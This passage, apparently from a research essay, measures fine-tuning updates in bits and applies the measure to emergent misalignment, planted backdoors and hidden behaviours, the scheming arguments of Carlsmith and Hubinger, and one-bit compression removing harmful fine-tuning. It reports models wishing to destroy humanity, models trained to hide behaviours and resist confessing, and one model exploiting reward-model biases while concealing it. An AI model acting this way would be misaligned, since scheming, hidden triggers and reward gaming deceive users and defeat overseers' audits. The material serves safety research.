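Each extra bit in an update's description doubles the number of candidates, so guessing soon becomes hopeless. A 208-bit update is one of about 4 × 10⁶² possibilities. Morris and colleagues found theirs with 90,000 graded answers because each training step used the results of earlier ones. An update with a short description can therefore take a lot of work to find, but good training methods require far less than blind search.

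### From 208 bits to a hundred billion

The table below compares the main measurements in bits. The counts exclude the base model, which every decoder already has. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they also exclude the code that applies the update, and each trained number counts as 16 bits.

| Update | Model and task | Bits | Score kept | Other things the decoder gets free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
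| 13 numbers in TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 208 | 91% (untrained: 76% or 88%) | Random matrices |
| 50 of 5,000 random changes, Gan and Isola | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | about 400 | 87.1% (untrained: 79.8%) | List of seeds, noise generator |
| Rounded TinyLoRA student, Zhu, Alur and Kang | Qwen3.5-4B, four domains | 3,426 to 7,987 | 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy | Random matrices |
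| Short program, Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358, script included | 72.2% (78.4% with 1.2 × 10⁶ bits) | Python libraries |
| d90, 207 numbers at 32 bits, Aghajanyan and colleagues | RoBERTa-Large, paraphrases | 6,624 | 90% of the full fine-tuning score | Random projection |
| 20,000 slopes in MeZO, Malladi and colleagues | 66-billion-weight model, any task | 3.2 × 10⁵ | The fine-tuned weights exactly | Seeded random directions |
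| One vector per layer, Gröger and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, labelled tasks | 6.4 × 10⁵ | 74.6% (LoRA: 74.5%), averaged over 18 models | Nothing else |
| Smallest sufficient adapter, Prasad and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B, GSM8K | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 63% on the training problems | Nothing else |
| Rank-1 LoRA after reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 4.8 × 10⁷ | Same as full fine-tuning | Nothing else |
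| Changed weights only, Mukherjee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | about 5 × 10⁷ | 70.0% (with Adam: 69.5%) | Nothing else |
| UltraDelta at 0.2 bits per weight | WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 38.8% (uncompressed: 41.6%) | Positions of kept changes |
| DARE with 95% deleted, Deng and colleagues | WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 5.6 × 10⁹ | 47.1% (uncompressed: 54.9%) | Positions of kept changes |
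| Signs in BitDelta, Liu and colleagues | Llama 2-7B Chat, GSM8K | 7 × 10⁹ | 20.2% (uncompressed: 22.7%) | Token tables |
| Signs plus low rank, Li, Song and colleagues | Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 62.5% (uncompressed: 67.5%) | Nothing else |
| All weights at 16 bits | Any 7-billion-weight model | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | The fine-tuned weights exactly | Nothing else |

The largest and smallest figures differ by a factor of more than 500 million. Much of this gap comes from whether the update is restricted before or after training. TinyLoRA and the d90 experiments restrict it before, so training can only find solutions within that limit. BitDelta and DARE start with a finished delta from full fine-tuning, which includes changes that hardly affect the model's behaviour. They keep some information about a large share of the weights because identifying the changes that matter would take too much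 computation.

The methods also differ in what they preserve. The seed and slopes from MeZO reproduce every fine-tuned weight, BitDelta is designed to match the fine-tuned model's output on general text, and a TinyLoRA adapter only has to score well on mathematics problems.

For the shortest entries in the table, the counting rules affect the length more than the methods do. The 208 bits for TinyLoRA exclude the code that builds the adapter. Including a script like the ones Vergara-Browne and colleagues count would make the TinyLoRA program about as long as the short program for Olmo3-32B. For the longest entries, a few thousand bits of code are negligible, but letting the decoder repeat the training can shorten the description by a factor of a thousand or more, as with SmolLM3.

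Each figure in the table is an upper limit on the bits needed for the result beside it. The rows also differ in model, test and standard of success, so a smaller number doesn't always mean a better method.

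## Do small updates add abilities or select existing ones?

Counting gives a firm limit on what a short update can teach. A random ten-digit number carries log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33.2 bits, so a list of 10,000 such numbers carries about 332,000. An update of 208 bits, the length of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers, can turn a base model into at most 2²⁰⁸ different models. There are about 2 to the power 332,000 possible lists, so almost none of them has a matching update. Even the best of the 2²⁰⁸ models would almost certainly get no more than nine of the 10,000 numbers right. (Any one model has a chance of about 2⁻²²¹ of getting ten or more right, and 2²⁰⁸ candidates are too few to make up for that.)

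If a model solves thousands of mathematics problems after such an update, nearly all the content of its solutions must come from the base model. The update is also too small to identify the right answer to each problem separately. If the base model solves each of 10,000 problems once in 256 attempts, identifying a correct attempt takes 8 bits per problem, or 80,000 bits in total. A 208-bit update must instead strengthen some tendency that helps with many problems at once.

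The limit applies to arbitrary facts, and some new abilities need far less information. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet a program that knows only the rules can become a very strong player by playing millions of games against itself. Even a long reinforcement learning run that builds an ability from scratch can have a short description, because the description's length doesn't include computing time. But TinyLoRA's decoder does no such learning, because the base weights and random matrices fix all 2²⁰⁸ possible results before training begins.

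### Telling elicitation from teaching

Elicitation makes a model show an ability it already has, while teaching gives it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous ability, but teaching one takes more information. A test before fine-tuning can't distinguish the two cases, because a model may get the same score whether it lacks the ability or has it but doesn't show it.

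An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025), measured how many parameters must be trained to elicit a capability. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, storing 100 trained values takes 1,600 bits and storing 10,000 takes 160,000, plus a seed to regenerate the random choice of parameters.

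The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve, so closing the last few percent takes many more parameters. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it reaches 99% only at about 130,000. The pattern held across task formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. But the small number of parameters doesn't by itself prove that the model already had the ability. Proving that requires comparing tasks the model already knows with tasks it doesn't.

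Excess description length (EDL) is a measure designed for this comparison. It builds on the earlier scheme in which a sender and a receiver train identical models, except that the receiver already has the questions and the sender transmits only the answers. The total cost is the sum of the losses ℓᵢ on each answer just before the model trains on it. Part of that cost would remain even with the final model, because some answers are unpredictable. EDL subtracts this part:

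EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Three invented cases with 1,000 yes-or-no answers show how the measure works:

| Case | Loss during the first pass, in bits per answer | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability already present | Falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first 20 answers, then stays there | 0.1 | 9 bits |
| Ability absent | Falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over all 1,000 | 0.1 | 450 bits |
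| Random answers | 1 throughout | 1 | 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally good, but one absorbed 50 times as much information during training. EDL doesn't measure capacity. A model could memorise the random answers with enough passes, but their EDL is zero because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's best performance.

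The claim that elicitation needs few bits would be circular if "elicited" just meant "learned from few bits". *Bits That Count* addresses this with controlled experiments that causally link the patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

EDL also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate made the loss in the first case fall over 200 answers instead of 20, EDL would rise from 9 bits to 90, even though the model and its final score would be the same. Learning the answer format also raises EDL. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that this increase appears early in training and is separate from acquiring an ability.

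### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Much of the dispute about reinforcement learning depends on a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability q per attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, and reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model's score rises to 99%, while the trained model's stays at 60%.

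*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as RLVR training continues. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and six popular training algorithms performed similarly. The paper concludes that the base model limits what current RLVR methods can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's answers, could add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked. This fits the earlier estimate that worked answers carry far more information than rewards.

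Tests with large values of k can overstate a base model's ability, because some of its successes may be lucky answers at the end of bad reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

Whether an ability is already in the base model is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. Selecting an answer takes 8 bits if its probability is one in 256 and 20 bits if it is one in a million. With 32 attempts per problem, a model would find a one-in-a-million solution on only about one problem in 31,000, so direct training on such problems would teach it almost nothing.

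A model might learn to solve a hard problem indirectly, by training on easier ones. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, the whole solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and will practically never appear. If practising the steps on easier problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the whole solution appears in 35% of attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities in a similar way, by improving simple subtasks that the model can already solve and combining them into reasoning paths that the base model lacked. It also cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier to harder problems, can take a model beyond what its base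 model can do. In the ten-step example, both sides could claim to be right, because the base model could already do every step but nobody would ever have seen it complete the solution.

### Borrowing a few tokens

If reinforcement learning mostly selects, it should be possible to get its benefits from the base model with a little guidance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version that they had trained with GRPO. Both models processed the same partial answer at every step. Where their most probable next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, it sampled from the base model. These are the results on 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts each:

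| Method | Solved per attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, base model's top token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, and the base model wrote the rest, including most of the mathematics. In the first row after the base model, making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered a third of the gain. Picking that one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes 17 bits.

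The remaining choices contain more information than the 4% figure suggests. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per answer, and it had to choose them afresh for every problem. An update that changes little of the text may therefore still need a long description. Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, but this didn't reproduce the benefit.

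The experiment also tests whether the gain comes from making the model less random, which explained much of the gain from Kulkarni and colleagues' tiny adapters. It applies power sampling to the base model, raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling the results. An answer that was four times as likely as another becomes 256 times as likely. On MATH-500 this raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. The base model was already sampling at a reduced temperature of 0.6, so power sampling would have shown a larger gain over fully random sampling. The limit of 8,192 tokens may also have lowered its scores, since more of its long answers ended in repetition or without a final answer.

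With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 40% of the problems and the base model 30%, so training had not yet narrowed the range of problems it could solve. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% and the combination of the two models 67.5%, so the trained model evidently failed on some problems that the base model could solve with guidance. This supports the view that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range, but it doesn't show that the base model could have made the choices it borrowed from the trained model on its own. Where the two models disagreed, the base model's own top token worked much less well.

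### A harmful disposition from narrow training

Selection can also affect how a model behaves towards people. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning models on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests, with code containing security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time when asked about other subjects. Some answers were misogynistic, and some expressed a wish to destroy humanity. The fine-tuning data contained no such statements, so the model must have got them from pretraining.

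*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) used the same data to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. Each model answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, 100 times each, and another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The instruction-trained version of the model gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 3.4% of the time with a rank-32 adapter. The difference held across four random seeds.

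They then varied the rank, with one run for each:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter, at rank 1, produced the most general misbehaviour. It and the rank-32 adapter produced the least of the behaviour in the training data. The rank-32 run gave 5.1% here but 3.4% in the main comparison, so single runs can be quite inaccurate. Still, the fall in general misbehaviour from rank 1 to rank 64 is large.

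### Reusing a persona

Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to a direction in the model's internal state, which they call a misalignment persona. They find it by subtracting the average internal state over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. In their account, a low-rank adapter can't easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training lowers the loss by strengthening the existing persona instead. Full fine-tuning can build that mechanism, so it doesn't strengthen the persona.

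Several measurements support parts of this account. The direction already separates misaligned from aligned answers in the base model's internal states, so fine-tuning didn't create it. The rank-1 adapter moved the internal state towards the persona (cosine similarity +0.17), the rank-64 adapter moved it less (+0.05), and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away (−0.10). Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved it away, so only the movement towards the persona under LoRA is specific to the insecure data.

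Adding the direction to another model that shared only pretraining with the original raised the share of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction is a single vector of 5,120 numbers, or about 82,000 bits. The effect is small, but the same vector was added for every question, so the variety of the answers must come from the receiving model.

The evidence that the persona is a useful shortcut is more mixed. Before fine-tuning, a small push towards it lowered the loss on insecure code at a rate of 0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. The same push also lowered the loss on secure code at a rate of 0.37, so most of the benefit may relate to writing code in this format rather than to writing insecure code.

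A rank-1 adapter on all the main matrices of this model has about 8.4 million numbers. By the earlier rule of thumb, that is enough to memorise 6,000 answers of about 2,800 tokens each, and most short pieces of code are well below that length. The adapter probably had enough capacity for the data, so the restriction to one direction per matrix, or the way training moves the adapter's two factors, is a more likely cause than a shortage of bits.

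The low-rank models' broad misbehaviour probably isn't just an early stage of training that ends when the narrow skill replaces it. If it were, full fine-tuning should pass through the same stage, but misaligned answers stayed at or below 0.75% at every checkpoint, even when the model had barely begun to write insecure code. Raising or lowering the learning rate and making more passes through the data didn't produce the misbehaviour either. Nor did a penalty that kept the update small, which suggests that the update's structure matters more than its size.

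Another experiment fits the idea that training selects a persona because of what the examples imply. Drake and Eberstadt added a note to the training prompts that described the insecure code as a legitimate, requested security exercise, so the examples no longer implied a persona that secretly writes unsafe code for people who trust it. In a single run with a rank-32 adapter, the note reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

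A different kind of experiment also suggests that fine-tuning selects existing behaviors. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial tasks that each had two valid ways of answering. They first trained it to use one way everywhere, then retrained it to use the other in a single subject area. The better the model had learned a task beforehand, the more the change spread to other areas. In language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, they also found that training on good examples from almost any one subject and type of task could undo most emergent misalignment. A model that switches between existing behaviors would be easy to switch back, but broad learning from good examples could have the same effect.

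### Where the rank pattern breaks down

Full fine-tuning on openly harmful data can still cause emergent misalignment. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers to about 22% of the questions, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The rate was 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after extreme sports advice, even though both were separately rated as more explicitly harmful than the bad medical advice.

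The medical update was also not low-rank. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only its leading directions, the misbehaviour returned gradually as they added more directions. Removing the persona direction from the finished model reduced the misbehaviour from 21% to 10%. But in a model with 7 billion weights, steering away from the persona during training raised it from 24% to 50%, apparently because training compensated for the steering.

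Their explanation is that medical advice lies closer to general misbehaviour inside the model than code does, so training on it produces general misbehaviour directly, whatever the rank. This is plausible but hard to test, because their direct measure of that distance barely separates medical advice from code. They also didn't train a low-rank adapter on the medical data, so their claim about rank is a prediction in that case. According to their summary of earlier work, Turner and colleagues obtained emergent misalignment from such advice with both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, in models of various sizes.

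Even with insecure code, the pattern does not hold for every model. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code but showed only a borderline rise in misaligned answers, from 0.5% to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, the opposite of the result for Qwen2.5-32B.

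Studies differ on which rank produces the most misalignment. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at a rank of about 50, where Drake and Eberstadt found that misalignment had already fallen steeply. Both studies suggest that restricting an update can make a model generalise more broadly from narrow training.

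## How much room is left for dispositions nobody trained for?

A fine-tuned model can pass every test its trainers set and still have a tendency they never intended, as emergent misalignment shows. A weight update with no spare room could hold only what training required, but the trained parameters can usually store far more than the training signal specifies. An extra disposition may also take very few bits. If both points hold, lack of space can't rule one out.

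### Many updates fit the same scores

The rank-1 adapter that Thinking Machines Lab trained on MATH has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store roughly 6 million arbitrary bits, so it must have at least 2 to the power 6 million settings that each make the model behave differently. Suppose someone tested every setting on the same 320,000 attempts, the number graded during training. Each attempt is either right or wrong, so there are at most 2 to the power 320,000 possible sequences of results. On average, at least 2 to the power 5.68 million settings produce each sequence.

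Most of those settings would produce nonsense outside the test, and no training run would reach them. Still, different models can get the same scores. For example, a disposition that takes effect only when a prompt contains a certain phrase doesn't change the scores if the phrase never appears in the test.

Some updates have no such spare capacity. In the 13-parameter TinyLoRA run and in continued pretraining on code, the training signal could supply far more bits than the adapter could hold. The argument that training supplies fewer bits than the update can hold works best for reinforcement learning with ordinary adapters or full fine-tuning, and for supervised training on small datasets.

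### What a new link costs

Imagine that the base model's internal state has directions for 100,000 conditions, such as a request to correct spelling, and for 100,000 behaviours, such as making mistakes. Choosing one of each takes 2 × log₂ 100,000, or about 33 bits. A rank-1 update can then link them. If u is the direction for the condition, v the direction for the behaviour and s the strength of the link, adding s·vuᵀ to a weight matrix W gives

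W′x = Wx + s(uᵀx)v

When an input has no component along u, uᵀx is zero, so the update doesn't change the output. When the condition holds, the update shifts the output towards the behaviour.

The figure of 33 bits is a best case, since it assumes that the decoder can list all these directions from the base model. Without such a list, writing out u and v for a layer 4,096 numbers wide would take about 131,000 bits. Real directions also overlap, so the update would affect ordinary inputs too. If their component along u is a tenth as large as that of the intended inputs, they get a tenth of the push. A condition that excluded ordinary inputs better would take more bits to specify.

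The length of a prompt gives a less hypothetical estimate of how much information a disposition takes to specify. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours. For most kinds of behaviour, they made the training examples by prompting the original model with a description of the behaviour and keeping the answers that complied. One behaviour was to add spelling mistakes when the user asks for corrections. Describing it takes about ten words, or 170 bits at 17 bits per word. The original model could evidently follow such a description at least some of the time, so it already had most of what the behaviour requires. A disposition that depended on knowledge or skills the original model lacked would take more bits.

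### Room is not a cause

A 33-bit link would use about a sixth of TinyLoRA's 208 bits, although TinyLoRA might be unable to express a particular link because its random matrices fix its options in advance. Even an adapter with no spare capacity could store the link by replacing other information. The adapter for code could lose 33 bits of memorised wording, which would raise its total loss by about 33 bits on a dataset of about 20 billion bits, a change too small to notice.

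Although a lack of space in the weight update is poor evidence that a disposition is absent, plenty of space is no evidence that it is present. If a training run formed one of ten billion possible links at random, it would have a one in ten billion chance of forming any given link.

Something has to make a particular disposition far more likely than that. Someone may have planted examples of it in the training data. Gradient descent may favour it because steps towards it also raise the reward or make the training answers more probable, as strengthening a misaligned persona did in training on insecure code. Or the starting model may already have had the disposition.

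A tight limit on the update offers least protection against the last possibility, because it applies only to what fine-tuning adds. If the base model already misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase, an update of zero bits leaves that behaviour intact.

Methods that look for changes can also be worse at detecting behaviours that were already in the starting model. Shenoy and colleagues propose an introspection adapter, a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it has learned. They tested it on two hidden behaviours. When fine-tuning introduced the behaviours after the adapter was trained, models with the adapter described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were in the starting model throughout, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without the adapter, the models never described them.

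### Does a schemer have a shorter description?

Scheming is an especially worrying disposition that nobody would train for on purpose. In Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), a schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AIs. It must understand its situation, have goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and see good performance as a way to achieve them. A schemer that plans well gets the same rewards as an honest model, so the rewards alone can't distinguish the two. The dispute over whether training would produce schemers is therefore partly about which of the two it would favour for other reasons, such as having a shorter description.

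In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argued that schemers have the shorter description. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. All capable models need roughly the same first two parts, so the difference in length comes from the goal. A model that directly values what its trainers want has to store everything they want, however complicated. A schemer can store any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out what the trainers want each time it runs. The schemer's advantage therefore grows as the trainers' aims get more complicated.

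Pretraining could remove much of this advantage. If a base model already represents both "what the trainers want" and "gold coins", pointing to either takes about the same number of bits, perhaps 17 to pick one concept out of 100,000. Hubinger considers models that store a pointer, but thinks the pointer must be complicated to pick out exactly the right thing in every case. How complicated it must be depends on how well the base model's concept matches the trainers' aims, and his argument leaves that match open.

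Carlsmith doubts that goals are so easy to separate from the rest of a system. In people, values are mixed up with habits, tastes and patterns of attention. If AI systems are similar, changing one goal won't be enough to make a schemer. The extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect may also need weights, which would make the schemer's description longer.

He also warns against confusing a simple goal with a common type of goal. Many long-term goals could motivate scheming, so schemers may outnumber other models that score well, even if no single schemer is especially simple. The number of such goals can offset their complexity. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, 1,024 possible goals that each need ten extra bits are together as probable as one goal that needs no extra bits.

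### Ten bits or ten thousand

Hubinger describes the problem as being some number of bits "underwater". He suggests that combining several models might be enough to correct it if training favours schemers by 10 bits, but that developers might have to redesign training altogether if it favours them by 10,000. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

The meaning of these figures depends on why description length would matter. One of two possible reasons Carlsmith distinguishes is that a simpler goal leaves more weights free for earning reward. This effect is tiny for a model with 7 billion weights, since at 2 bits per weight, saving 10,000 bits frees 5,000 weights, less than a millionth of the model. The saving might matter a little more early in training, when the model has fewer useful capabilities. By the same arithmetic, a schemer that needs 10,000 bits *more* than an honest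 model would fit easily, so lack of room doesn't rule one out.

The other reason is that training may be more likely to produce simpler models, even when more complex ones earn the same reward. If every extra bit halves a model's probability, a description 10 bits shorter makes schemers about a thousand times as likely, and one 10,000 bits shorter makes them more likely by a factor with over 3,000 digits. The same rule would favour honest models just as strongly if scheming needed the longer description.

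Carlsmith cites some evidence that training favors simple functions. Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights are more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones, and that training often finds functions with roughly the same probabilities. But this evidence is far too coarse to show whether a ten-bit difference in description length matters. Description length also depends on the language chosen, so a function that is ten bits shorter in one language could be longer in another.

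Training can also overcome a large numerical advantage quickly. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the remaining candidates, a hundred steps are enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, these steps can favour non-schemers only if they do better than schemers in reward or in something else that affects training.

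Gradient descent may be unable to reach a model even if the model has a short description. Changing "collect coins in this episode" to "collect coins for ever" may take only a few bits. But gradient descent moves in small steps, and Carlsmith points out that making a goal slightly more long-term might bring no extra reward, because the model still couldn't expect to escape retraining. He doesn't rule out that gradient descent could find a path, since spaces with billions of dimensions often contain routes that nobody would guess.

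### Storage is paid once, computation every time

Schemers need more computation than honest models. In Hubinger's account, an honest model acts on its goal directly, while a schemer has to reason that doing what the trainers want for now will serve its own goal later. What it works out about the trainers' wishes is in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each input, and doesn't have to be stored in the weights. A schemer can therefore have a shorter description than an honest model and still be slower.

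The number of bits needed to store a disposition and the computation needed to run it can vary independently. A large table of memorised answers takes many bits to store but little computation to use, while two short lines of code can start a calculation that runs for years. Adding the rank-1 link from earlier to the weights requires no extra computation at run time, because the new matrix is the same size as the old one. A conditional habit can therefore run without extra computation, while scheming may require planning on every task.

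Whether training penalises that planning depends on where it takes place. A standard language model does nearly the same arithmetic for every token whatever it is computing, so silent planning doesn't make it slower, though it does use layers that could have done something else. Planning in written reasoning adds tokens. If a schemer used 50 tokens per answer for its plans and honest answers took 1,000, its answers would be 5% longer. A penalty on length would then discourage scheming, but a reward for correct answers alone would not.

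Hubinger thinks that a strong preference for speed would harm models too much for developers to adopt it. He cites experiments in which the smallest translation models that could fit their training data did worst on new data. But those models were narrower, so they had fewer weights and also did less computation, and the experiments can't show which of these caused the harm.

Carlsmith expects schemers' extra reasoning to count against them more than their simple goals count in their favour, though he isn't sure that either matters much. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that a preference for both speed and simplicity would probably disfavour deception. Hubinger considers deception the default outcome of training, while Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts its probability below 1%. None of these estimates is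 based on a measured number of bits.

### Behaviours hidden on purpose

Researchers have tested the demand side of the argument by planting hidden behaviours in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for a single pass over the data. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour.

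When asked, many of the models readily confessed to the behaviour that a small adapter had trained into them. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained a second small adapter to make the models resist confessing, and added it to the first. Confessions became much rarer, which made the behaviour harder to discover, but every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

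The adapters had far more capacity than they needed. If they covered all the main matrices, each had about 830 million numbers and could hold about 1.7 billion bits. Even at 2,000 tokens each, the 6,000 conversations would contain about 12 million tokens. *AuditBench* used the same rank for every adapter, so its results don't show how small an adapter could be and still produce a hidden behaviour.

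Other experiments used fewer examples of the behaviour or smaller models. In one group of models that Shenoy and colleagues trained, only 6% to 15% of the 10,000 examples showed the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trained conditional behaviour into a model with 360 million weights, using both rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoned training data can reliably give an adapter a backdoor, which is a behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. This is a practical risk because people share hundreds of thousands of adapters online.

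A backdoor can also be a separable part of a delta. In *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one model on clean data and another on the same task with a backdoor, then subtracted the first set of weights from the second. Adding the difference to a model planted the backdoor, and subtracting it weakened the attack.

Finding a hidden behaviour is harder when nobody knows what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator ordinary chat access to each model and let it make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The rate rose to 58.0% with their best extra tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue. Hidden behaviours were much easier to find in models trained on documents than in models trained on conversations.

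With an introspection adapter, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time. In a model with 14 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer performed 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter on every layer. Adding one fixed vector to the internal state made correct descriptions 2.4 times as frequent. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models already contain the information and that a small change is enough to make them report it. The ability to describe a hidden behaviour may therefore take as few bits to add as the behaviour itself.

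The tool has two weaknesses that matter for scheming. It often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, and it was better at finding separate habits than the aim behind them. One test model had learned to exploit 52 biases in a system that scores answers, and to hide this. Its answers disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never disclosed that it was trying to get high scores.

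The experiments are good evidence that a modest update can hold a hidden behaviour. But someone deliberately trained in all these dispositions, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

### Does one-bit compression remove harmful training?

If an unwanted disposition occupies part of a delta, compressing the delta might remove it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with BitDelta in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*. They measured each delta from one of four chat models, so it contained only what an attacker's fine-tuning had added.

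In the first attack, they fully fine-tuned each model on 100 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 100 other harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. In the second attack, they planted a backdoor with 100 harmful answers to requests that ended in three made-up words and 100 safe answers to requests without them. The last two columns show how often the model gave a harmful answer when the made-up words were present, after five passes through the data:

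| Chat model | Harmfulness before the attack | After it | After it, one-bit delta | Backdoor success | Backdoor success, one-bit delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 1.10 | 3.34 | 1.13 | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 2-13B | 1.01 | 3.69 | 1.46 | 65% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.88 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 76% | 16% |

Compression nearly undid both attacks on the Llama models but hardly affected the backdoor in Mistral. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that Mistral relies on a fixed safety prompt, which even a damaged harmful update can override. The first attack barely worked on Qwen, so there was little for compression to undo. Two standard methods that compress all the weights instead of the delta changed the harmfulness scores by at most 0.1.

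Some of the backdoors were also poor examples of a hidden disposition. Without the trigger, Qwen gave harmful answers 84% of the time, more often than with it, and Mistral gave them 53% of the time. Training produced something close to a conditional behaviour only in the Llama models.

BitDelta must have removed the backdoors by distorting the update rather than by leaving too little space for them, since one bit for each of billions of weights is far more than a backdoor should need. The distortion may come from BitDelta treating an unchanged weight as if it had decreased. If a short training run moved a tenth of the weights by equal amounts and left the rest unchanged, the average change would be a tenth the size of each real change. BitDelta would then shrink every real change tenfold and shift all the other weights slightly downwards. Tuning the scales on text without the trigger would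 not restore the backdoor.

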